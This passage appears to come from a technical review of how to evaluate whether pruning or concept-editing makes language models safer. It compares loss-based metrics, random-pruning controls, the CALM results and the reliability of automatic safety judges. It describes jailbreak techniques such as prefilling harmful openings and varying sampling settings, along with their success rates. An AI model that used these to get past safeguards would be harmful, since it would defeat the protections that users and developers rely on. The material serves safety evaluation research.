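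None of the pruning studies discussed here measures how much of the probability lost by harmful answers goes to other harmful answers. The closest is *The Benchmark Illusion* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which examines correct answers to harmless questions after ordinary pruning. Wen and colleagues removed half the weights of Qwen3-8B with Wanda and asked it factual questions in nine languages. The pruned model no longer produced some correct answers under greedy decoding, although it still picked them from a list. The first token of these answers typically ranked third or fourth among the candidate tokens. Asked when the Azores were discovered, the original model answered "Around 1427" and the pruned one "the 15th century". Wen and colleagues counted the second answer as wrong, but it is a vaguer version of the first.

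After pruning, sampling often recovered correct answers that greedy decoding no longer gave. Pruning cut the share of questions answered correctly by greedy decoding from 46.9% to 37.8%, but the share with at least one correct answer in ten samples fell only from 57.0% to 56.3%. If harmful answers behave the same way, ordinary pruning could raise the loss on a harmful text and even remove it from greedy output, but a user who retries a few times would still get it. However, Wen and colleagues tested no harmful requests and report the ranks of first tokens, not the total probability of all correct answers.

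The evidence for targeted pruning is more encouraging. In the Mistral-7B experiment described earlier, the loss on refusals fell as the loss on unsafe answers rose, which suggests that much of the probability went to refusals. Orgad and colleagues report that their pruned models went back to refusing even when an attacker supplied the opening words of a harmful answer. When they also disabled refusal, the models often produced incoherent text. In both studies, the researchers learned how the models behaved mainly by reading or judging what they wrote.

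### When a few texts can stand in for the rest

However, harmful answers may all depend on the same thing in the network, in which case pruning that damages it should make them all less likely. In the extreme case, every harmful answer becomes less likely by the same factor, so their total probability also falls by that factor and a single test text is enough to measure the fall. Orgad and colleagues provide some support for this shared dependence, since weights they found using one type of harm also mattered for others.

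Whether a given pruning works like this has to be tested, and results from training are mixed. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that one training step on a single pair also raised the probability of answers similar in meaning to the preferred one, while unrelated answers hardly changed. In the unlearning experiments, by contrast, paraphrases gained the probability that the target answer lost. Zhao and colleagues found a more limited failure in their two-token test. Standard reinforcement learning, which directly lowers the probability of only those bad outputs that the model happens to sample, reduced the total probability of bad outputs quickly at first but then made little further progress. A method that searched for the remaining bad outputs reduced the total much further.

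An evaluator who relies on a few harmful texts therefore has to check that loss also rises on others. The check needs harmful answers that were not used to choose which weights to prune, and these should vary in the kind of harm, the wording and the way the answer begins. The smallest rises matter more than the average, because the harm that remains after pruning will be concentrated in the answers whose loss rose least.

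If 300 harmful answers sampled at random from the original model all become at least 100 times less likely, the evaluator can be 95% confident that answers that fell by less accounted for no more than about 1% of the original model's probability of answering harmfully. She still knows nothing about harmful answers that the original model rarely wrote. This is a serious gap for long answers, because those rare answers include slight rewordings of the 300 she tested. A 200-token answer becomes 100 times less likely if its average loss rises by only 0.023 nats per token, which a small change in style could produce. She could check for this by rewording each tested answer several times and scoring the new versions. If some of them became more likely after pruning, the tested answers were not representative.

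## Does it matter which tokens become less likely?

An average over all the tokens of an answer hides where in the answer the loss rose. Suppose two developers prune the same model in different ways, and in both cases the total loss on one 100-token harmful answer rises by 10 nats. The average rises by 0.1 nats per token, and the answer becomes about 22,000 times less likely. But the two pruned models could behave very differently, as in this invented case:

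| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in loss on the first token | 10 | 0.1 |
| Rise in loss on each of the other 99 tokens | 0 | 0.1 |
| Total rise | 10 | 10 |
| Probability of the first token, before and after | 0.5 → 0.00002 | 0.5 → 0.45 |

Model A almost never starts this answer, but if someone supplies the first token, it continues exactly as the unpruned model would. Model B still starts the answer nearly half the time.

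B's answers depend on which tokens gained the probability that the harmful continuation's tokens lost. If each of those tokens had a probability of 0.5 before pruning, B has moved a little under 0.05 to other tokens at every step. If the other tokens are synonyms, B gives harmful answers as often as before. If they break off the answer ("Actually, I can't help with this"), B finishes fewer than one in 100 of the harmful answers it starts.

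The change in A would be even easier to overlook in a longer answer. A 10-nat rise on the first token adds only 0.025 nats to the average over 400 tokens.

### Safety training acts mostly on the opening

Model A is an extreme case, but safety training seems to produce something like it. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with the base models, which have had no safety training. They collected answers to 330 harmful requests from a version of GPT-3.5 with its safeguards bypassed, then ran these answers through both versions of each model. At each position, they computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two versions' next-token probabilities, which was much higher over the first few tokens than later.

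The divergence compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens, whereas the loss depends only on the probability of the token in the text. But Qi and colleagues also plotted the chat model's loss on 100 harmful answers, and it too was highest at the start of the answers.

A high loss at the start does not by itself indicate safety training, however, because openings are harder to predict. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) measured the probability that two base models gave to each token of 256 harmful answers and 256 refusals. In both kinds of text, the probability started low, rose sharply after the opening and then levelled off at around 0.5. An evaluator should therefore look at how much pruning changed the loss at each position rather than how high the loss is.

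Lyu and colleagues use the same pattern to explain why safety training acts on the opening of a response. Even a base model can continue a refusal once it has begun, so training has little left to correct. Their proof assumes that later tokens are almost certain, and they acknowledge that this is an idealisation. In standard training, the gradient on the correct token's score is proportional to how far its probability falls short of 1. At a probability of 0.5, the gradient is still half its maximum, so the argument explains why later tokens change less, but not why they would stay unchanged.

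Qi and colleagues tested how much the opening of an answer matters by supplying it themselves. The base Llama model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when its answer had to start with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. The Llama chat model almost never answered harmfully on its own, but it did so 42.1% of the time when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer and 57.0% of the time when given the first 40.

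They then trained the chat model further on 256 examples in which a refusal follows a harmful opening of up to 100 tokens. This made the model diverge more from the base model at later positions. The harmful rates fell to 2.8% with five supplied tokens and 4.5% with 40. Another attack supplies no opening and only varies the sampling settings, such as temperature, until the model happens to start differently. The training cut that attack's success rate from 54.9% to 11.3%, so later tokens matter even when nobody supplies the opening.

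### What remains at later positions

In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) call a token "base-favored" at a given position if the base model gives it a higher probability than the safety-trained model does. They compared Llama-3.1-8B with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ordinary instructions and on harmful requests with an opening supplied to get past the refusal. Over the first three positions, they counted about 45 base-favored tokens for harmful requests and 30 for ordinary instructions. From the sixteenth position or so, the counts were 35 and 25. In a related measurement on harmful requests, the divergence between base and safety-trained models fell from about 1.8 near the start to about 0.5 later.

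Bach and colleagues take the later base-favored tokens as a sign that safety training was incomplete. The counts alone don't show this, because they are highest at the start, where training changed the model most. The two models also come from different releases, so some of the differences may be unrelated to safety.

Which tokens become less likely matters more for a loss measurement. The most common were an end-of-text marker, brackets, line breaks and quotation marks, and few were harmful words. A harmful answer written as a numbered list contains many line breaks, so its loss could rise noticeably even if pruning changed only how the model formats lists.

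Even so, the differences at later positions affect behaviour. When Bach and colleagues lowered the scores of base-favored tokens at every step of generation, the success rate of an attack that supplies four opening tokens fell from 47.5% to 0.2%. Most results on ordinary benchmarks changed by no more than a point or two. Because the intervention covered every step, it does not separate the effect of later tokens from that of the first few after the supplied ones.

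### Models that reason before they answer

The first token is a poor predictor of whether reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, will comply with a harmful request. *First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu et al., 2026) studied three such models, made by training Llama and Qwen models on the output of DeepSeek-R1. Nearly all the answers sampled from the two smaller models began with a word like "Okay" or "Alright", even when the model went on to refuse. Pruning could make such a model refuse far more often without changing the loss on "Okay". It could also raise that loss by replacing "Okay" with "Alright", without making the model safer.

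The first token still influences what follows. Yang and colleagues measured how strongly reasoning models' internal activity pointed in a direction associated with refusal, and compared each with an ordinary chat model from the same family. The reasoning models' activity pointed less strongly in that direction, and the gap widened at the first generated token, by 189% of the signal's average size in the Llama pair and by 100% and 20% in the two Qwen pairs. Forcing the answer to begin with the word "Safety" reduced the share of harmful answers from 49.2% to 20.1% in the 7-billion-parameter model and from 37.4% to 4.5% in the 8-billion-parameter one. Longer openings, such as "Let's think about safety first.", did not work consistently better.

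Different safety training methods affect different parts of the response. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that assesses each request before answering. The difference between its safety-trained and untrained versions is spread over the assessment, peaks near the token that states the decision, and then fades. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trains models to reason about safety and reports a difference from the base model that stays high throughout the response. An evaluator who looked only at the first five tokens would miss most of the change in either model.

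Most prewritten harmful answers also contain no reasoning. A reasoning model would assign such an answer a low probability from the first word, whether or not it was harmful, because the answer doesn't start with "Okay".

### Splitting the loss in two

The total loss divides exactly into a part for the first $k$ tokens and a part for the rest:

$$-\log p(y \mid x) = -\log p(y_{\le k} \mid x) \;-\; \log p(y_{>k} \mid x, y_{\le k})$$

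The loss on the opening tokens measures how likely the model is to begin the answer. It also gives an upper bound on the probability of untested answers with the same opening, because the probability of an opening is the total probability of every continuation that starts with it. If pruning lowers the probability of "Sure, here is" to 0.00002, all the harmful answers that start this way have a combined probability of at most 0.00002. The loss on a complete answer gives no such bound for other answers. However, the bound covers only one opening, and the model may still comply by starting with "Step 1" or "First".

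The loss on tokens after the opening describes a model that has already been made to comply, because teacher forcing supplies the harmful opening. This loss matters when an attacker can write the start of the answer, as anyone running an open-weight model can, or when random sampling produces an unusual start. In ordinary use, a model that reliably refuses never reaches those later tokens.

Neither the loss on the opening tokens nor the loss on later tokens is enough to show how the model behaves in use. A large rise in loss on the opening tokens, with no change on later ones, suggests that the pruned model refuses more often but remains easy to misuse. If the loss rises only on later tokens, the model may be less able to give harmful help, may have become worse at writing, or may use different words.

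The best evidence on pruning itself is the token-by-token comparison by Si and colleagues described earlier. Its result is closer to model A than to model B, though later tokens also change somewhat. However, the plots appear to show individual examples rather than averages over many answers. Orgad and colleagues saw a return to refusal after a supplied harmful opening, which suggests that pruning can also affect tokens beyond the first few.

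### Who wrote the test answers

A text can have a high loss simply because its style is unfamiliar. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) measured GPT-2's perplexity on personal stories written by people and on versions rewritten by three AI systems. The originals averaged 22.8, and the rewrites averaged 17.7 (GPT-5.4), 20.7 (Claude Sonnet) and 21.8 (Gemini 3.1 Pro). The rewrites told the same stories, yet the largest drop in perplexity corresponds to a drop in loss of about 0.25 nats per token, more than twice the change in the example of models A and B.

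Models also predict their own text more easily than text from other sources. *Role-Aware Artificial Intelligence Across Augmentation and Automation in Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2026) reports that human-written text generally has a higher perplexity than text from the model doing the scoring. In *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), Llama-3.1-70B processed answers to 20 prompts, some its own and some from four other chat models, and its next-token predictions were more certain on its own answers. The base model showed no such difference.

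Comparing the loss on the same texts before and after pruning removes any effect of style that stays constant. But pruning can change how familiar a style is to the model, and how this affects the comparison depends on where the texts came from.

If the evaluator samples answers from the original model, pruning cannot lower the average total loss over all of them, because no model predicts the original's samples better on average than the original itself. By the bound derived earlier, the average loss on the harmful answers alone can fall only if the pruned model gives harmful answers more often. Careless damage to the model will therefore usually raise the loss on these harmful answers and look like a safety improvement. The evaluator also needs to know how much the loss rose on the original model's harmless answers.

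Texts from other sources do not have this bias, and the loss on them can rise or fall. For example, the loss on forum posts fell slightly in the GPT-2 model with 84 cut connections. But those posts did not follow a harmful request, so the loss on their opening words does not measure whether the model would comply with one. Answers by another chat model do follow a request, but they open the way that model usually does. If GPT-3.5 tends to start with "Sure!" and the pruned model's harmful answers start with "1.", the loss on the first token is measured on an opening that the pruned model would not have used anyway.

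The model's own answers represent harm that it really produces. Si and colleagues used them because a prompt labelled unsafe in a public dataset may not get an unsafe answer from the model under study. They decided what to prune using the first 50 tokens of each answer, which gave the pruned model an unsafe rate of 2.17%, compared with 5.33% for 25 tokens and 3.83% for 100. They suggest that short answers give too little context and long ones wander off topic. However, a model that usually refuses gives few harmful answers, all to requests where its safeguards failed.

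### A test of perplexity as a predictor

In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) tested whether perplexity predicts a safety outcome. They studied fine-tuning, not pruning, and measured the original model's perplexity on safe answers, not harmful ones. They trained three base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to respond safely to harmful requests, using either fixed refusal sentences, ordinary chat-model answers or answers that explain why the request is harmful. They then trained the models further on 10,000 harmless instructions, which weakened the safety training. A judge then scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 1 (safe) to 5.

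Lower perplexity went with a smaller rise in the harm score. The correlation was between 0.49 and 0.67 within each of the three combinations of model and dataset, but only 0.28 across the pooled results, which means that perplexity accounts for about 8% of the pooled variation in the harm score's rise.

Similar perplexities can accompany different harm scores, as two versions of Llama-3-8B show. In the first, the explanatory answers had a perplexity of 3.58, and the harm score rose from 2.35 to 3.34. In the second, fixed refusals placed after a harmful opening had a perplexity of 3.59, and the score rose only from 3.98 to 4.13. By the study's measure, the second version kept its safety better, but only because its harm score was already high.

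Perplexity also differed greatly between answers that were equally safe. On a small batch of harmful requests, a fixed refusal had an average loss of 6.74 and an unrelated fixed sentence 7.09, while safe answers written for each request had a loss of 1.23. Length may explain part of the difference, since opening tokens are hard to predict and make up most of a short sentence. Zhang and colleagues recommend perplexity as a way to screen training methods that takes little compute, but not as a substitute for testing safety directly. Harmful-continuation loss has a similar weakness because it also depends on how familiar a text is, and no comparable study has shown how well it predicts what pruned models write.

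### What to report

An evaluator who publishes a harmful-continuation loss should report the change in loss at each token position, or at least separate totals for the first token, the next few and the rest. For a reasoning model, it makes more sense to count positions from the point where the model decides whether to comply. She should also state the source of the answers, the sampling settings, where she cut the answers off, and whether she also used them to choose which weights to prune. Scoring answers from two sources is an easy further check. If the loss rises on the model's own harmful answers but not on another model's answers to the same requests, the pruning may have changed little more than the model's style.

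## How can lost harmfulness be told apart from lost fluency?

Pruning can make a model worse at predicting any text, and the loss on harmful answers then rises along with the loss on other text. A rise of 0.5 nats per token on burglary instructions is little evidence that the model became less harmful if the loss on cake recipes also rose by 0.5. An evaluator therefore needs a baseline, such as the change in loss on harmless texts, on safe answers to the same requests, or on the same harmful answers in a model pruned at random.

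### Subtracting the rise on harmless text

Write $\delta(y)$ for the rise in average loss per token on a text $y$ of $T$ tokens, with $p$ for the original model and $q$ for the pruned one as before:

$$\delta(y) = \frac{1}{T}\left[\log p(y \mid x) - \log q(y \mid x)\right]$$

The excess rise on harmful text is the difference between two averages:

$$E = \bar{\delta}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{\delta}_{\text{benign}}$$

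$E$ is the rise in loss on harmful answers minus the rise on benign ones, so if the loss rises by 0.5 on harmful answers and 0.1 on benign ones, $E$ is 0.4. A model can have a large $E$ even if it no longer works. The GPT-2 model that gradient ascent made incoherent has an $E$ of 5.4 nats on toxic posts, but its loss on ordinary text also rose by 11 nats. The evaluator should therefore report the benign rise as well as $E$.

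The benign texts must also be about as predictable as the harmful ones, because damage can affect predictable and unpredictable text differently. Suppose pruning moves a tenth of the probability at every position to a uniform spread over 100,000 tokens. The loss on a token with an original probability of 0.5 rises by about 0.1 nats, but a token with an original probability of one in a million becomes almost twice as likely, so its loss falls. If the benign texts are less predictable than the harmful ones, this damage produces a positive $E$ without any specific effect on harm.

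The harmless text should also match the harmful text in length, format and style. However, a close match in subject can make $E$ understate the effect of pruning. Advice on securing a house before a holiday uses much of the same knowledge as burglary instructions, so a pruning that removes knowledge of locks would raise the loss on both.

The comparison text can change the picture completely. Beniwal and Singh switched off feed-forward components linked to toxicity in a small Llama model. Perplexity rose from 8.9 to 10.9 on one collection of texts and from 13.0 to 135.4 on another. (These figures are rough, since the starting perplexity of the same model on the second collection varies between 9.3 and 13.6.)

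The subtraction also does not necessarily make loss a better guide to behaviour. In the seven models of Suau and colleagues, the rank correlation between the rise in perplexity on toxic comments and the fall in toxic output was 0.29. Subtracting the rise in perplexity on Wikipedia text, on a log scale, lowers the correlation to 0.14 (calculated for this reference). Seven models are too few to show whether subtraction helps, and Wikipedia text is a poor match for toxic comments.

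### Pruning at random

Another control is to prune the same number of weights at random, several times over, and subtract the average rise on the same harmful answers:

$$R = \bar{\delta}_{\text{targeted}} - \bar{\delta}_{\text{random}}$$

Comparing targeted pruning with a random control avoids the problem of matching texts. Some pruning studies include such a control, and Suau and colleagues ran a similar one on MPT-7B, though they damped neurons rather than pruning them. Halving the activity of neurons linked to toxicity cut toxic output by up to 2.3 times, while perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 0.92. When they halved the activity of random neurons instead, in five runs, perplexity got worse but toxicity hardly changed. General damage therefore does not explain the fall in toxicity. However, they ran this control only on the text the model wrote, not on its loss on toxic comments.

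Pruning the same number of weights can do different amounts of damage. Most weights matter little, so zeroing 0.001% of them at random will barely affect a model. Any set of influential weights will look special by comparison, even if removing it only ruins the grammar. A stricter test is to prune at random until the loss on ordinary text has risen as much as it did under targeted pruning, then compare the losses on harmful answers.

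People can also judge fluency directly. Suau and colleagues asked annotators to compare the toxicity and coherence of continuations generated with and without their intervention. They conclude that coherence drops more often when toxicity falls, but their figures show only a weak link. The continuation generated with the intervention was less toxic in 39% of the cases where it was less coherent, 35% where it was equally coherent and 40% where it was more coherent. Lost coherence therefore seems to explain little of the fall in toxicity.

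### Safe and harmful answers to the same request

The evaluator can also pair each harmful answer $y_h$ with a safe answer $y_s$ to the same request. With $\ell$ for the average loss per token, the margin is

$$m(x) = \ell(y_h \mid x) - \ell(y_s \mid x)$$

A positive margin means that the safe answer is more predictable to the model than the harmful one. The average change in the margin is the excess rise $E$ computed with safe answers instead of benign texts. But safe answers are more than a control for fluency, because becoming less likely to refuse is itself a safety problem.

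The unsafe win rate is the share of the $n$ requests with a negative margin:

$$\text{UWR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[m(x_i) < 0\right]$$

A lower figure is better. Extreme values cannot distort it because each pair counts once, but it discards most of the information. A pair whose margin moves from −0.01 to 0.01 counts as a success, while a pair whose margin grows from 0.1 to 3 leaves the figure unchanged.

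Both measures depend on how the answers in each pair are written. Suppose the harmful answer has 50 tokens and a perplexity of 4, and the safe one has 200 tokens and a perplexity of 3. Perplexity favors the safe answer, but its total loss is 220 nats against 69 for the harmful answer, so the model is far more likely to write the harmful text word for word. Style matters as much as length. Zhang and colleagues found that rigid refusals have a moderate to high perplexity, while the most natural responses have a perplexity below 3. The same model could therefore give a harmful answer a lower perplexity than a rigid refusal but a higher one than a natural reply.

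Even with perfect pairs, a model can assign the safe answer a higher probability than the harmful one in every pair and still write a different harmful answer. Suppose it refuses with probability 0.3, writes "Wait until they leave" with probability 0.001 and writes "Try the back door" with probability 0.6. If the test pairs the refusal with "Wait until they leave", the model passes, but it gives burglary advice 60% of the time. The preference training that Razin and colleagues studied has much the same flaw because it also considers only the two answers in each pair.

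### Removing harmful concepts from Llama 3

*Keep CALM and Avoid Harmful Content* (Belo, Soares and Guimaraes, 2025) reports perplexities on both safe and harmful answers, which makes it possible to try these controls. Its method, CALM, edits the output vector of the model's last layer, just before the model turns it into next-token probabilities, rather than pruning the model.

To find out what to edit, they collected last-layer vectors for harmful answers, safe answers and ordinary conversation. They first "whitened" the vectors, which means rescaling them so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and equally spread. After subtracting what harmful and safe answers share with ordinary conversation, they extracted the main directions along which each kind of answer varies, and called these directions concepts. A rotation then lines up each concept with its own axis. While the model writes,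 the software replaces each vector $v$ with

$$\tilde{v} = W^{-1}Q^{-1}PQW(v - \mu) + \mu$$

Here $\mu$ is the average vector, $W$ whitens the data and $Q$ rotates it. $P$ sets the axes of the harmful concepts to zero, and the inverse matrices undo the rotation and whitening. Like pruning, this method can remove more than its target, because a direction that is common in harmful answers may also carry information that safe answers need.

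One test model was a version of Llama 3 8B with its refusals removed. The increases in log perplexity below were calculated for this reference from the published perplexities.

| Concepts removed | Harmful perplexity | Safe perplexity | Log rise, harmful | Log rise, safe | Unsafe win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.03 | 5.47 | – | – | 46.16% |
| 2 | 6.77 | 5.45 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 36.77% |
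| 5 | 9.26 | 8.75 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 54.55% |
| 10 | 10.64 | 9.32 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 45.56% |
| 20 | 18.80 | 13.19 | 1.14 | 0.88 | 38.79% |

Removing five concepts raised harmful perplexity by half, but safe perplexity rose even more, and the model now preferred the harmful answer in more than half of the pairs. Harmful perplexity alone would have made this look like a success. With 20 concepts removed, harmful perplexity tripled and exceeded safe perplexity, but safe answers had also become far less predictable. Removing two concepts had a smaller effect on harmful answers and no visible side effects.

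The log rises are approximate because they come from averaged perplexities. The correct calculation would average the losses, which gives less weight to extreme cases. With 20 concepts removed, the standard deviation of the harmful perplexities is 41.2, more than twice their mean, so a few answers must have become extremely improbable. This may be why the two controls give opposite results. Removing 20 concepts looks better on the difference in log rises (0.26 against 0.12), while removing two looks better on the unsafe win rate.

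Belo and colleagues summarise their results by giving a point to whichever method has the best value in each column. CALM gets 17 of 24 points against ProFS, an earlier method that also removes directions linked to harmful text. But the points can come from different versions of the same model. For this Llama model, CALM gets the point for lowest safe perplexity with two concepts removed and the one for highest harmful perplexity with 20 removed, so no single version has both advantages.

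The unsafe win rate also varies widely with the test texts. The unedited chat version of Gemma 2 scored 12.12% on these question-and-answer pairs and 99.63% on a collection of longer conversations. A version of Phi-3 edited with ProFS scored 6.36% on the pairs and 82.13% on the conversations. A developer who had used only the pairs would have thought both models fairly safe.

### What the edited models wrote

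Belo and colleagues also had the models answer four sets of harmful prompts and used Llama 3.3 70B as a judge. The table shows how many answers the judge considered harmless. "Forced opening" means they added the start of a harmful answer to the request.

| Model | Version | Unsafe win rate | Requests | Forced opening | Questions | Provocations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, refusals removed | Unedited | 46.16% | 26 | 8 | 27 | 109 |
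| | ProFS, 10 directions | 28.08% | 40 | 13 | 38 | 122 |
| | CALM, 2 concepts | 36.77% | 28 | 11 | 24 | 94 |
| | CALM, 20 concepts | 38.79% | 103 | 87 | 169 | 149 |
| Gemma 2, chat | Unedited | 12.12% | 28 | 34 | 164 | 65 |
| | CALM, 2 concepts | 5.86% | 22 | 8 | 143 | 49 |
| Phi-3, chat | Unedited | 4.85% | 166 | 8 | 411 | 105 |
| | ProFS, 10 directions | 2.42% | 82 | 27 | 367 | 43 |

The comparison omits the Llama version with five concepts removed. Among the edited Llama versions shown, the one with 20 concepts removed has the worst unsafe win rate but gave by far the largest number of harmless answers on every set. Uncorrected harmful perplexity also ranks this version first, as the judge does. The version with two concepts removed, which looked like the best trade-off, gave fewer harmless answers than the unedited model on two of the four sets.

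The Gemma result casts more doubt on the controls. Harmful perplexity rose from 6.36 to 79.05, while safe perplexity rose only from 3.66 to 7.11. These are increases of 2.52 and 0.66 in log perplexity. The unsafe win rate halved. The edit worked by every comparison between the paired answers, but the judge found fewer harmless answers on all four sets. Phi-3 shows a similar pattern on three of the four.

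Either the perplexity measures or the judge could be wrong here, and there are good reasons to doubt the judge. When the standard chat version of Llama 3 answered the 500 requests, the judge rated only four answers harmless, compared with 26 for the version without refusals. That is hard to believe if the judge counts refusals as harmless. Some other counts are exactly zero where similar versions score dozens, which may mean that those tests never ran. Belo and colleagues themselves warn that the low counts of harmless answers raise doubts about the evaluation.

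The judge might also count garbled text as harmless, which would favour the damaged 20-concept version. The paper's printed examples from the edited Llama are fluent but not always safer. When asked about making money, the unedited model suggested legal alternatives, while the edited one listed illegal activities in detail.

### An older safety score

Researchers compared perplexities on harmful and harmless text well before CALM. Hosseini, Palangi and Awadallah (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Metrics to Measure Representational Harms*, tested 24 models of the GPT-2 and BERT generation on 6,541 statements about 13 demographic groups. GPT-3 had written the statements, and human annotators had rated each one from 1 (benign) to 5 (very harmful). The statements do not come in pairs, so the score compares every harmful statement about a group with every benign one:

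$$S = \frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m} F\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{PPL}(h_i)}{t(h_i)},\; \frac{\mathrm{PPL}(b_j)}{t(b_j)}\right)$$

Here $h_i$ is one of $n$ harmful statements, $b_j$ is one of $m$ benign ones, and $t$ is the toxicity rating. $F$ is 1 if the first value is larger, 0 if it is smaller and 1/2 if they are equal. The score is therefore the chance that a random harmful statement has a higher scaled perplexity than a random benign one, and a perfect model scores 1.

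All 24 models scored below 0.5 for every group, which Hosseini and colleagues call far worse than ideal. But in every model, harmful statements had a higher average log-perplexity than benign ones. The scores are low largely because the metric divides each statement's perplexity by its toxicity rating. A harmful statement rated 5 scores higher than a benign one rated 1 only if its perplexity is more than five times as high, which is a log-perplexity gap of more than 1.61 nats per token. The average gap in GPT-2 XL is 0.22. Without the division, GPT-2 XL would score about 0.56 instead of its published average of 0.28, assuming its log-perplexities are roughly normally distributed.

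To validate the score, Hosseini and colleagues compared it with other measures of bias against women. One of these, Regard, uses a classifier to rate text that the models write, so it comes closest to a test of behaviour. Its correlation with the safety score was 0.11, across only seven models. Correlations with two measures of gender stereotyping were 0.20 and 0.15 for models that predict the next word, and about −0.5 for models like BERT, which fill in missing words. They conclude that their score captures something the others miss. It may, but a score that measured the wrong thing could produce the same correlations. The score correlated at 0.68 with the same score on a second dataset, which shows some consistency between datasets but doesn't test what the models write.

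Their experiment with compressed models shows how easily weakness can be mistaken for safety when using this score. They trained 23 smaller models to imitate GPT-2, a form of compression called distillation. All 23 predicted ordinary text worse than GPT-2 did, yet 19 had a better safety score. The one with the best score, 0.375 against GPT-2's 0.289, had an average perplexity of 75.5 on four standard benchmarks, compared with 26.3 for GPT-2. But the weakest model scored only 0.267, so a weaker model doesn't always score better. Weaker models may tend to score better partly because their perplexities vary more from one statement to the next, so dividing by toxicity changes fewer of the comparisons.

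## How reliable are generated answers and automatic judges?

In the CALM experiment, perplexity and the judge disagreed about the same edited models. The judge has the advantage of scoring text that the models actually wrote, but the measured rate of harmful answers also depends on how the evaluator collected the answers and how often the judge was wrong.

### From a request to a rate

A generation-based evaluation starts with a set of harmful requests, such as the 400 in the public HarmBench collection. The evaluator sends them to the model, either unchanged or reworded to get past its safeguards. She chooses between greedy decoding and random sampling, and sets the temperature and maximum answer length. The model writes one or more answers to each request, a judge labels them, and the evaluator reports the share of requests that got a harmful answer.

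Each of these choices can change the rate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines 160 requests that an earlier comparison of attacks treated as harmful. One of them asks for tips on using adult dating apps, which no reasonable policy forbids. A pruned model that declined to answer it would get a better safety score even though it had become less useful.

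The length limit matters because some answers begin with a refusal and then comply. A limit of 50 tokens could cut off such an answer before the harmful part, or stop a reasoning model before it reaches its answer. Chouldechova and colleagues also cite evidence that measured attack success falls as answers get longer, perhaps because judges make different mistakes on long texts.

### What different judges count as harmful

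The simplest automatic judge searches an answer for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses this method on models pruned with Wanda and magnitude pruning, and counts an attack as successful if the answer lacks the usual signs of refusal. Keyword matching takes almost no computation, but it checks only for refusal wording, so it counts an answer that apologises and then complies as safe and a string of random words as harmful.

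Safety classifiers are language models trained to label answers as safe or harmful. Two widely used examples are Llama Guard and HarmBench's classifier, a fine-tuned Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters. Such classifiers recognise dangerous content in many wordings, but some give little weight to whether the answer addresses the request or would help anyone.

Graded rubrics are another attempt to measure that. StrongREJECT uses a language model to judge whether the answer refuses and to rate how convincing and specific it is, each on a scale from 1 to 5. An answer with no specific information counts as a refusal, and warnings attached to a useful answer do not lower its score.

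Choosing a judge therefore also means choosing a definition of harm. Suppose pruning damages a model's knowledge of chemistry, so that it confidently gives instructions that would never work. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of judges, would count these answers as harmful because they show an intent to comply. *HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) would count them as harmless because its definition requires a harmful answer to be unsafe, relevant and useful. Telling the judge which definition to apply may not help. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges and found that they rarely changed their verdicts when given a definition of safety that differed from their own.

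### A test with known answers

Yang and colleagues built a set of more than 3,500 request-answer pairs to test nearly 20 judges and other measures of harmfulness. Each request comes with four harmful answers and eight harmless ones. Three of the harmless answers are safe (a refusal, a warning and a redirection), three are irrelevant, and two are useless. One useless answer repeats the request, and the other agrees to help but stops there.

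A judge gets 0 for a request unless it rates all four harmful answers above all three safe ones. If it does, it gets 0.5, 0.75 or 1, depending on whether its lowest rating for a harmful answer is below, equal to or above its highest rating for an irrelevant or useless one. The other columns below compare the harmful answers with one kind of harmless answer at a time.

| Judge | Overall | Refusals | Irrelevant answers | Empty agreement |
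|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal keywords | 0.005 | 0.303 | 0.221 | 0.230 |
| Llama Guard | 0.112 | 0.172 | 0.151 | 0.204 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.392 | 0.533 | 0.270 | 0.331 |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.436 | 0.577 | 0.754 | 0.299 |
| StrongREJECT with GPT-4o | 0.750 | 0.945 | 0.864 | 0.632 |
| Word overlap (ROUGE-1 recall) | 0.823 | 1.000 | 0.750 | 0.976 |

A judge gets no credit for a request if it misses even one of the four harmful answers. The HarmBench classifier scored 0.577 on every kind of safe answer, most likely because it almost never flagged a safe answer but missed at least one harmful answer for about 42% of requests. It agreed with human labels on 82.5% of HarmBench's own validation answers.

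Answers that agreed to help but gave no actual help misled even the judges that had instructions about them. Another judge prompt, from JailbreakBench, tells GPT-4o to treat such answers as safe, yet GPT-4o gave them an average harm score of 0.961 out of 1. For a request about stealing a neighbour's puppy, it scored a bare promise of a step-by-step guide higher than actual instructions. Such scoring could inflate the measured harm rate of a pruned model that still offers to help but has lost the knowledge to do so.

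The best existing measure was ROUGE-1 recall, which doesn't use a language model. It is the share of words in a reference harmful answer that also appear in the answer under test. Some of its advantage may come from length, because a one-sentence refusal or a reply of only "Sure" can't contain many of the reference's words. Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 300 examples, some labelled by word overlap, and it scored 0.896.

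### Garbled answers

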